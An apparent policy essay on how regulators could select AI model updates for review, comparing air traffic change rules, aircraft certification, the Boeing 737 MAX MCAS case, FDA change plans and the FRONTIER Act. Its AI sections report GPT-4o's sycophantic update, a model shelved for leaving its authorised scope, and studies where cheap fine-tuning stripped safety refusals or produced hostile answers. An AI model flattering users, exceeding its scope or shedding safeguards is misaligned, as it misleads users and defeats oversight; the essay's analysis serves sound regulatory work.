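The rules are in Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which has applied since January 2020 and which Britain kept when it left the EU. They cover changes to the functional system, meaning the procedures, people and equipment that together deliver an air traffic service. New radar software is such a change, and so is a new shift pattern for key staff if it could affect safety. In Britain, the CAA handles these changes as follows:

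1. The provider submits its change management procedure and may not use it until the authority has approved it.
2. At least 30 days before a change, the provider sends in a notification form with the relevant documents.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the form, the authority decides whether to review the change. If it knows too little to decide, it asks for more information.
4. If it decides against a review, it issues a "No Review" approval and the provider may go ahead. Otherwise it tells the provider to wait.
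5. In a review, the authority examines the provider's safety argument and approves or rejects it.

The provider needs approval again (step 1) whenever it materially changes the procedure. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATM/ANS.AR* (2017) advises national authorities to check that the procedure covers the whole life of a change, states who is responsible for what, and requires staff to produce the evidence needed under the regulation. If the procedure doesn't suit a particular change, the provider needs approval to depart from it.

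The safety argument is a claim supported by a body of evidence. It normally has to show that the system will be as safe after the change as before. A provider may accept a temporary drop in safety if a later improvement will make up for it, or a permanent drop if the change has other benefits. It has to justify either choice, and the change must not create an unacceptable risk. A control centre that wants to replace its radar software might argue that the new version detects converging aircraft as early as the old one, and support this with a trial in which both ran side by side. An official who doesn't know how to write radar software could still ask whether the trial included the busiest hours.

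The 30 days in step 3 cover only the decision whether to review. The CAA sets no time limit on the review itself, whose length depends on the complexity of the change. For a major project of many changes, the CAA examines a sample of the safety documents and decides on the whole project from what it finds. It warns providers that they may have to postpone the planned start if they send these documents shortly before it.

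The CAA treats some changes more lightly. A provider does not have to notify the CAA when it replaces a faulty component without affecting how the equipment operates. It must notify the CAA of a new safety manager, but only to keep the CAA's records current. In Australia, an airline needs approval for the same appointment. The CAA receives so many instructions amending local air traffic manuals that it replies only to those it wants to review. If the provider hears nothing for 30 days, it may apply the instruction.

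The notice period varies between countries. In its notification form under the same regulation, titled *European Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/373*, the Irish Aviation Authority asks for 10 working days' notice of a routine change, 35 of a non-complex change and 90 of a complex one. The authority may review any of them.

### How the authority chooses

Under point ATM/ANS.AR.C.035 of the regulation, the authority must choose by criteria that are specific, valid and documented. At a minimum, it has to review a change if the combination of two factors is significant:

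- the likelihood that the safety argument will be complex, or unfamiliar to the provider
- the severity of the possible consequences.

The criterion directs officials to the changes where the provider is most likely to have reasoned badly and where bad reasoning would do the most damage. The likelihood of an accident is not one of the factors, because the provider's estimate of it is part of the argument that a review would check, and the authority could hardly rely on that estimate in deciding whether to review.

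How unfamiliar an argument is depends partly on the provider. EASA tells authorities to consider how new the change is and how capable the provider is, including how well its safety management works. The same new software could therefore need a review at a small airport but not at a national control centre that has installed it before. The authority judges severity while the provider is still planning the change and little is known, so EASA recommends a cautious estimate.

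EASA also suggests that an authority may skip routine changes that the provider has consistently assessed and carried out safely. The authority may choose to review every change with very severe potential consequences, however simple the argument looks, because people often misjudge low probabilities when they have little information. It may also review some changes at random to check whether its criteria are missing flawed arguments.

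An earlier EU rule relied more on severity. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1315/2007* (2007) required authorities to review a change if its hazards fell into one of the two most severe classes or if it required new aviation standards. EASA's *CRD 2014-13* records that the authority's freedom to choose which changes to review based on risk was among the most contentious issues in the consultation on the current rules. The choice also depends heavily on expert judgement. Fumagalli (2019) developed a scoring system for the EASA staff who decide which changes to review, and described it as the first attempt to standardise how those experts decide.

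### Three AI updates

An AI regulator could choose in the same way. In this example, which uses invented figures, the likelihood of a complex or unfamiliar argument runs from 0 to 1, and severity runs from 1 (users are annoyed) to 1,000 (many people could die). The regulator multiplies the two and reviews any change that scores 10 or more.

| Update | Likelihood of a complex or unfamiliar argument | Severity | Score | Review? |
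|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that cuts off long answers | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | No |
| Letting the model operate a web browser | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| A large new round of training | 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 | Yes |

The bug fix scores low because the developer has made hundreds like it and can easily show that nothing else has changed. But the regulator could not exempt every change that a developer calls a bug fix. Suppose a safety filter blocks harmless chemistry questions. Loosening the filter to fix this might also let through questions about chemical weapons. With a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 500, this fix would score 50, the same as the browser.

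The browser scores high because the developer's original argument about cyberattacks no longer holds. The developer needs a new argument, and if this is its first model with a browser, it has never written one for such a model. By its fifth model with a browser, the likelihood might have fallen to 0.05 and the score to 5, below the threshold. A regulator that followed EASA's suggestion and always reviewed severe changes could still examine the change.

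The new round of training scores highest. Further training can unintentionally change a model's abilities, whereas a developer that adds a tool can at least say what it added. After further training, the developer has to test widely and argue from the results, including about abilities it did not think to look for. A regulator would probably want to review every such update.

At least initially, the criterion would send a larger share of changes to review in AI than in air traffic control. Air traffic providers have made many kinds of change often enough to treat them as routine, whereas many arguments about frontier models are unfamiliar to everyone, including the regulator. Most changes that add abilities would therefore go to review until developers had a record of getting them right.

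### What selective review would solve

Even a modestly selective system would save a lot of work. Reviewing all 120 changes in the earlier estimate would take about 11 teams. If the regulator spent one day on each notification and reviewed a fifth of them for 20 business days each, it would need 600 business days a year, or about three teams. If it reviewed half, it would need six teams.

It also divides the work sensibly, since the developer runs the tests and writes the argument while officials look for gaps in the reasoning. The AI Office could do this with the Model Reports it already receives, without repeating the developer's work, though it would sometimes need access to the model to check a doubtful result.

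A regulator can approve a change procedure without locking in today's test methods, the outcome that defenders of notice fear. According to EASA, air traffic authorities focus on the parts of a procedure that the regulation requires and leave out how the provider manages the project. An AI regulator could likewise approve only the rules on which updates the developer must notify it of, who signs them off and which ones have to wait. The developer could then adopt a better test without approval, but it could not on its own stop notifying the regulator of new tools.

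Selective review can also allow for urgent repairs, which prior approval would delay. EASA lets the authority provide for urgent changes, such as a response to volcanic ash, when it approves the change procedure. An AI developer could release a repair immediately under an emergency route that the regulator had already approved. The regulator would need to define emergencies narrowly so that developers did not use this route for ordinary changes.

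The air traffic rules also require a provider to tell other providers affected by a change and to agree with them on shared assumptions. Changes to an AI model can similarly affect the developer's customers. A bank might use a model in customer service on the assumption that it can only write text, and would want to know before the model could use a web browser. The Code sets deadlines for sending updated reports to the AI Office, but those deadlines don't cover telling customers.

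In the browser example, the developer would have to notify the AI Office by 2 May to release the change on 1 June. The office would then have a description of the plan but no test results, because the evaluations start on 3 May. It would have to decide from rough information whether to review the change, as air traffic authorities do. If it did, the developer could miss its release date.

### Approving changes in advance

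The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different way to avoid repeated reviews of the same AI-enabled medical device, such as software for finding tumours in scans. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains that a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to avoid making a new submission for each significant change to a device.

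Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without further submissions. For the tumour software, the manufacturer's plan might be to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the last without raising more false alarms.

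An AI developer could write a similar plan for frequent, predictable updates, such as monthly training to reduce factual errors. The plan could also set limits on the results, so that a version that scored higher than its predecessor on cyberattack tests would fall outside the plan and need a review. Such limits would help catch unintended gains in ability, provided that the developer tested for them. But a general-purpose model has too many uses for a plan to include tests for all of them, whereas the tumour software has one job and a tester can measure how well it does it.

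The AI Act takes a related approach to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and is separate from general-purpose models with systemic risk. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or that alters its intended purpose.

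For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in its technical documentation. If the maker of the recruitment software had documented that the software would adjust its rankings as employers made hiring decisions, and within what limits, the maker would not need a new assessment for each adjustment. It would probably need one if it adapted the software to decide whom to dismiss, because the purpose would have changed.

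For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. In those cases, the exemption spares the provider from repeating its own check, and no official has approved the plan beforehand. The FDA's version is a better model for selective review because someone outside the company examines the plan before the changes begin.

### Licensed private verifiers

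The FRONTIER Act would give much of the checking to private organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the bill. The House received it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 and referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

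Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations". A developer would have to hire one if, over the past three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, which in the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

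The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but it would approve the verifiers rather than each developer's framework. To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its methods, explain how it would keep them up to date, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. An air traffic authority approves the provider's change procedure and then reviews some of the changes itself, whereas the department would approve the verifiers and rely largely on their reports.

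Supporters like the bill's flexibility. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for licensing verifiers to judge each framework "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification, expects competing verifiers to keep up with the technology better than fixed rules could. The approach would help with the lack of agreed standards for AI, because different verifiers could try different tests. But a developer could also look for the verifier with the easiest tests, and the department would have to detect this.

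In *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the Washington Examiner reported industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says the bill concerns only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

### Modified models under the FRONTIER Act

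According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a developer would have to publish a report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results by the time it released a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer could redact information to protect trade secrets or security, and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting rules.

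The text before the US House of Representatives defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, releasing the model's weights, and letting customers train the model further. The browser would qualify if it required a new assessment, even though the weights stay the same, but the bug fix would not.

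The large new round of training is harder to classify. If the retrained version had the same features and reached the same customers, the developer could argue that it had not changed how the model is deployed. It might still have to publish a report if the version counts as a new model, but the bill does not define "new". The bill also mentions further training alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests its drafters thought training could count as a substantial modification. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write more precise criteria. Until then, each large developer would apply the process described in its own framework.

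Verifiers would report at least every six months, and the department could demand an extra assessment after a substantial modification. If a verifier concluded that a change to a model had invalidated its earlier findings, it would have seven days to tell the department and the developer. But the bill's rules on reports and verification do not require the developer to wait for any of these reports, assessments or notices before releasing the change.

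In the browser example, the developer would publish its report by 1 June and release the browser that day. If the verifier concluded on 10 June that its earlier approval of the safeguards no longer held, it would have to report this by 17 June. The developer would have until 24 June to tell the verifier what it intended to do, and the verifier until 1 July to say whether that was enough. The developer would have to respond formally to the department by 8 July. People could use the browser throughout, unless the developer withdrew it or the government intervened.

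Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, whereas under Anthropic's draft bill the department would first have to persuade a judge. A verifier that discovered such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. For less urgent cases, this bill works like a notice system with regular outside checks. It could become selective review if the department or the verifier were allowed to hold back a substantial modification until the assessment was finished.

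### Honest notification

A regulator can only select from the changes it hears about. An air traffic provider decides whether an upgrade is too minor to report, and it describes the changes it does report. An AI developer that wanted to avoid a review could present a new tool as a small improvement, or split a large change into steps that each score below the threshold.

Prior approval has the same weakness, since a company can fail to apply. Selective review gives the company less reason to hide a change, because most notified changes can go ahead after a short wait. If the regulator has approved a procedure that lists the updates the developer must notify, it can prove that a missing notice is a breach. The air traffic rules also require a provider to correct its notification if the information changes materially.

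The authority can demand documents, enter premises and audit the provider. It normally plans its audits over a cycle of up to 24 months, as it does for airlines. A frontier model could change dozens of times in that period, so an AI regulator would need to check more often. It could compare a developer's internal release records with the notices it had received, and ask about every release that had no matching notice.

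Reviewing some notified changes at random would also deter developers from understating a change, because even an update that looked modest might be reviewed. EASA suggests random reviews for another purpose, testing the authority's criteria. However, they cannot reveal changes that a developer never reported. Customers or outside researchers may notice that a model can now use a browser, but they would find it harder to detect weaker monitoring or a small change in the weights. Officials would therefore need access to the developer's records even when nobody had complained.

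### Who bears the risk

Selective review can blur responsibility because people may mistake a decision not to review a change for a finding that it is safe. The CAA calls its reply in such cases a "No Review" approval. An AI developer that received a similar letter might tell customers that the regulator had approved its update, although nobody at the regulator had read the safety argument.

The CAA tells providers that its sampling is only a form of oversight and that "the risk of implementing the change ultimately remains with them". This principle, which ICAO also applies to airlines, covers even the changes that the authority reviews. It makes the provider's position clear, but managers may still relax because an official might catch their mistakes, and customers may still misread the letter as an approval. An AI regulator could make that misreading less likely by calling its reply a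 notice of no review and forbidding developers to advertise it as an approval.

A regulator that chooses which changes to review has to answer for its choices, because people would ask why it had not reviewed an update that caused a disaster. The air traffic rules require the authority to give a provider its reasons for reviewing a change if the provider asks, but they don't require it to give reasons for not reviewing one. An AI regulator could record a short reason in both cases, which would make its mistakes easier to find and its criteria easier to improve.

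Under the FRONTIER Act, people could sue a licensed verifier for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed only over deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, not by carelessness. They would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The department would, however, have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

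## Whether developers can tell which changes are significant

Approval, notice and selective review all require someone to decide first how significant a change is. The company usually decides, since it knows about the change first. If it wrongly treats a dangerous change as routine, the regulator may never look at it. Aircraft manufacturers have sorted their own design changes for decades, so their record is a useful test of whether this works. AI developers have a much shorter record, but it already includes a disputed decision and an admitted mistake.

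### Minor and major changes to an aircraft

A type certificate is the authority's approval of an aircraft design. Every change to the design normally needs approval too, through a procedure that depends on whether the change is minor or major. The American rules, in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, define a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The EU definition is almost the same, but it also covers environmental characteristics and data on matters such as pilot training.

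Under this wording, a change is major by default, even if nobody foresaw that kind of change, unless the company can conclude that it has no appreciable effect. The EU's AI Code has the opposite default, requiring a new Model Report only if the developer has grounds to believe that an update has "materially undermined" the old one.

"Appreciable" is still a matter of judgement, so the guidance in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* lists conditions that make a change major. Any one of them is enough. For example, a change is major if it:

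- needs a method of showing compliance that EASA has not accepted before for that kind of change
- needs a considerable amount of new evidence, or a considerable re-evaluation of the old
- alters the operating limitations
- introduces or affects a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

EASA adds examples for each engineering discipline, such as cutting a cargo door into the fuselage or modifying flight-control software in a way that makes the aircraft handle worse. For noise and emissions, it relies on ICAO's numerical criteria. A company in doubt should consult EASA and record its reasons. If the conditions make a change major and the company thinks this is excessive, it can ask for a lower classification, but EASA takes responsibility for granting it. CAA's *GM 21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type certificate (TC)* gives British manufacturers nearly identical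 guidance.

Specialists still disagree about how to classify changes. The definition was already some 40 years old when the FAA drafted new guidance on the question in 2009. The Modification and Replacement Parts Association (MARPA), an American trade group, complained that the draft "appeared to introduce more uncertainty", according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010). MARPA (2009) also argued that, contrary to the FAA's draft, the American rule does not oblige a company to classify a change at all.

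### The changed product rule

Manufacturers can keep developing one design for decades. The first Boeing 737 got its certificate in 1967, and the 737 MAX, certified in 2017, was the twelfth model derived from it. The changed product rule, section 21.101 of the American regulations, determines which safety standards a derived model must meet.

A changed design must normally comply with the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. The manufacturer may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the part in question, or if compliance would add little to safety or be impractical. Every major change needs approval, but only one classed as significant must meet the current standards by default.

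The FAA, not the manufacturer, decides whether a design change is significant, and it must consider the change together with all previous relevant design changes. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used in the original certification are no longer valid. The EU has the same rule. The FAA's (2022) guidance on the American version includes a section on the cumulative effects of successive changes.

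A rule for AI models would need a similar provision. Suppose a developer had to seek approval for any update that raised a model's score on a cyberattack test by more than 5 points over the previous version. Five updates of 4 points each would raise the score by 20 points without review. If the developer had to compare each update with the last version the regulator examined, the second update would need approval, because the score would have risen by 8 points.

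### Manufacturers that approve their own changes

Authorities do not have enough engineers to check every change, so they delegate. In the EU, a company with an approved design organisation can classify its changes as minor or major and approve the minor ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) also allowed such companies to approve certain major changes, in order to reduce the administrative burden. It limited this privilege to changes of limited novelty and to companies that had already handled similar changes well with EASA's involvement.

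EASA does not check everything in the remaining cases either. It decides what to check by considering how likely the company is to have missed a breach of the standards and what effect the breach could have, as air traffic authorities do when they choose which changes to review. It takes into account how novel, complex and critical the design is, and the company's record. The company proposes this assessment and must tell EASA about later difficulties that could change it.

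In the United States, the FAA allows manufacturers to do certification work on its behalf. Authorized representatives decide whether parts of a design comply. They are supposed to uphold the interests of the FAA and the public, but they are employees of the manufacturer.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The best-documented failure of this system is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but it quotes internal Boeing documents and draws on other official reviews.

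Boeing put larger engines on the existing 737 to compete quickly with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The old engines already hung close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the nose tend to rise further, and the pilot's control column did not resist as smoothly as the FAA requires. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

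According to the Seattle Times investigation *The inside story of MCAS* (2019), the first version of MCAS activated only when two kinds of sensor both indicated an extreme manoeuvre, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. When Boeing later found that it also needed MCAS at low speeds, it removed one of the two sensor conditions and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation.

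MCAS now relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, MCAS activated four times after another false reading, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

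### What the FAA did and did not know

The House Transportation Committee criticizes Boeing for playing down how much MCAS mattered. Boeing did disclose that the system existed. Its lawyer told the committee that employees had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some such information.

In 2013, Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. According to minutes quoted by the House Transportation Committee, they worried that presenting it as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and pilot training. They decided to use the name internally but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. An authorized representative agreed. The description was technically correct, because MCAS is part of the speed trim system,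 but it made a new function look like a small extension of an old one.

Boeing had a strong reason to prefer this description because of pilot training. The FAA has five levels of training for pilots who move to a variant of an aircraft they already fly, from A (reading, for instance) to E (a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself). Boeing designed the MAX to need no more than 16 hours at level B, which pilots can do on a computer, and its chief engineer listed MCAS as a risk to that objective. Companies have a reason to stay below a threshold when doing so reduces their obligations. EASA uses the same boundary when it classifies changes to pilot training data, treating differences up to level B as minor and higher ones as major.

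The FAA did not receive some of the most important evidence:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing kept citing this in internal documents but did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.
- In 2015, an authorized representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem, and a colleague answered that he did not think so. Boeing didn't pass these concerns on either.
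- On 30 March 2016, Boeing's senior managers approved the redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing of the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew of it.

The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the redesign. The engineers responsible for certification and the people who set the training level, who could have judged its significance, did not know about it.

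The FAA also chose badly which work to keep for itself. It first kept the approval of two safety analyses connected with MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers, which describe particular features of the aircraft, and none was specifically about MCAS.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA would probably have required such a paper if its engineers had fully understood the system. The paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

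The failure here came when Boeing and the FAA decided which parts of a major change deserved close attention. The line between minor and major changes did not fail, because the whole aircraft went through the FAA's approval process. Selective review of AI updates would require the same decision about what to examine closely, and it would depend on descriptions written by the developer. Under the current EU criteria for EASA's involvement, describing Boeing's change as an "addition to Speed Trim" would have made it look less novel than describing it as a new function that moves the tail without a command from the pilots.

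The case does not show how often delegation fails, because changes that a manufacturer has classified correctly do not lead to 18-month investigations. It also offers limited support for giving every decision to officials, since the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical staff on two other safety issues, the MAX's rudder cable and the Boeing 787's lightning protection.

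### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but restricted it in several ways:

- Manufacturers of large airliners must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. They must also report later discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what they have submitted.
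- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- The FAA must approve the individual employees who do certification work on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with that work.
- The FAA has to re-examine the changed product rule, so that it assesses changes from the perspective of the whole aircraft.

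The new disclosure duty closes the gap that Boeing used. A manufacturer must report such a system because of what it can do, even if the manufacturer doesn't consider it new. Reform of the changed product rule has been slower. The August 2026 eCFR text still has all three exceptions, and the section's history lists only one amendment since the crashes, made in February 2024 as part of new fuel efficiency rules.

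For AI, the equivalent would be a duty to report any update that lets a model take a new kind of action by itself, however the developer classifies it. Under the Code, if a developer decides that an update doesn't need a new Model Report, it doesn't have to send the test results that might have contradicted that decision.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed the release of an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

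OpenAI published an unusually detailed account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The model update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training a model on their ratings can teach it to agree.

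OpenAI put the update through its normal checks. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The checks OpenAI used to decide on a release did not include a test for sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence it had against releasing the update. OpenAI released it, and later called this the wrong decision.

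OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates.

This case is evidence against any system that relies on a developer's forecast. Under the earlier example's scoring method, a developer that expected a subtle change in personality might have put the likelihood of a complex or unfamiliar safety argument at 0.05 and the severity at 10. The regulator would not have reviewed the update, because the score of 0.5 is far below the threshold of 10. Even if the regulator had reviewed it, it might have missed the problem, because it would have seen the same favourable results and probably had no sycophancy test of its own.

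OpenAI was also able to correct its mistake by restoring the old version within days of users' complaints, although some people had already acted on the model's advice. It could not have corrected a similar error about a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

### The dispute over GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, without the system card that usually accompanied its main models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get one. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, replied that the model's improved performance made a safety report more important.

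Both positions are reasonable, because they compare GPT-4.1 with different models. GPT-4.1 was a large step up from its predecessor, GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved about 55 percent of problems and GPT-4o about 33 percent. But o3, released two days later with a system card, solved about 69 percent. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model did not surpass o3, had no new ways of interacting with users, and performed about as well as GPT-4o on the company's standard safety tests.

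Independent testing was less reassuring. TechCrunch reported in April that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had run about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. SplxAI suggested that the cause was the model's preference for explicit instructions, because listing everything a model should not do is much harder than stating what it should do. If that is right, an intended improvement in following instructions also made the model less safe.

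A rule has to specify which model a developer compares a new one with. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, a developer compares a new model's capabilities with those of the most capable model it has deployed, so a model like GPT-4.1 could often be released without a report. Comparing the new model with the one customers are replacing would catch more changes in behaviour, but would also require reports on many models weaker than others already on sale.

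### Names and set-ups

Version numbers are little help in telling which changes are significant. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness without renaming it, so a rule that applied only to new names would have covered none of them.

GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the opposite problem, a serious change released under a small step in version number. In ordinary software, people would expect modest improvements from a move from 6 to 6.1. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI recognised the problem before the public could use the model, which supports the view that a developer can classify its own changes. However, it did so by testing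 the finished model, and a much lighter check would have seemed enough judging by the name.

A model can also perform very differently without any change to its weights. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9 percent with alternative software that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task.

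The difference of 37 points came from the software around the model. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models, and a high score on puzzles does not make a model dangerous. But the surrounding software could also raise a model's score on a test of cyberattacks. A developer that improved this software would not have trained anything, and might not think of this as changing the model. It could also compare the old model in one set-up with the new model in a weaker one and conclude, sincerely or not, that little had changed. A rule would therefore have to require testing both versions in the same set-up, using the strongest one available.

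### How much an update can change

Several studies have measured what happens when developers or customters modify an existing model. They mostly concern models that companies have since replaced, so the figures show what can happen, not how current models behave.

Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, examined techniques such as giving a model tools, better prompts or a small amount of further training. They estimated that most of these techniques improved performance on a relevant test as much as using more than five times the computing power in the original training would have, and some as much as using more than twenty times. Further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

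These results point to a weakness in the European Commission's rough test, under which another company's modification creates a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A modification that used 1 percent would be far below this threshold, yet on some tasks it could improve performance as much as training the original model with five times the compute. The Commission also considers the actual effect on capabilities and risk, but a company that relied on the compute threshold alone would miss most of these changes.

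Small amounts of training can weaken safeguards, too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's customisation service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. The model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests. Training on harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. A customer or developer could therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident while training it to answer questions about insurance, for example.

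In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for example asserting that AI should enslave humans. The unmodified model did not do this. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict the result. A developer estimating how such training would affect risk would probably have considered only the risk of bad code.

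A change in test results can also mislead an official who sees only the scores. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, found that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84 percent in the March 2023 version to 51 percent in the June version. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised an early version of the study, which had used only prime numbers. They showed that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always "not prime", so the update had changed the model's usual answer but left its ability to recognise primes much the same.

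### Three ways to sort changes

A rule can sort changes by a fixed list, a numerical threshold or their expected effect on risk. The table applies each test to the cases above. The fixed list covers new model names, new tools, weaker safeguards and the publication of weights. The threshold is either the Commission's, which is one third of the original training compute, or a set rise in a test score. The table uses equivalents for the aircraft.

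| Change | Fixed list | Numerical threshold | Expected effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Misses it: same name, no new tool | Probably misses it: the tests did not measure sycophancy | Misses it: OpenAI expected a subtle change |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Catches it: new name | Unclear: OpenAI did not publish the computing power it used | Does not catch it: OpenAI expected no new risks |
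| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Catches it: new name | Unclear for the same reason | Catches it, once OpenAI has tested the model |
| Better software around GPT-6 Astra | Misses it, unless the list names such software | Catches it only by test score, and only if someone repeats the test | Depends on whether the developer foresees the gain |
| MCAS redesign, 2016 | Catches it if the list includes flight-control software | Catches it if there is a limit on how far the software can move the tail | Misses it: Boeing did not act on its engineers' doubts |

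It is still debatable whether GPT-4.1 should have been flagged as a significant change. The other cases suggest that expected effect is the weakest criterion when a company applies it before testing, because the company's expectation may be wrong. The same optimism that leads a developer to overlook a danger also leads it to classify the change as minor. The criterion works much better after the developer has measured the effect, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

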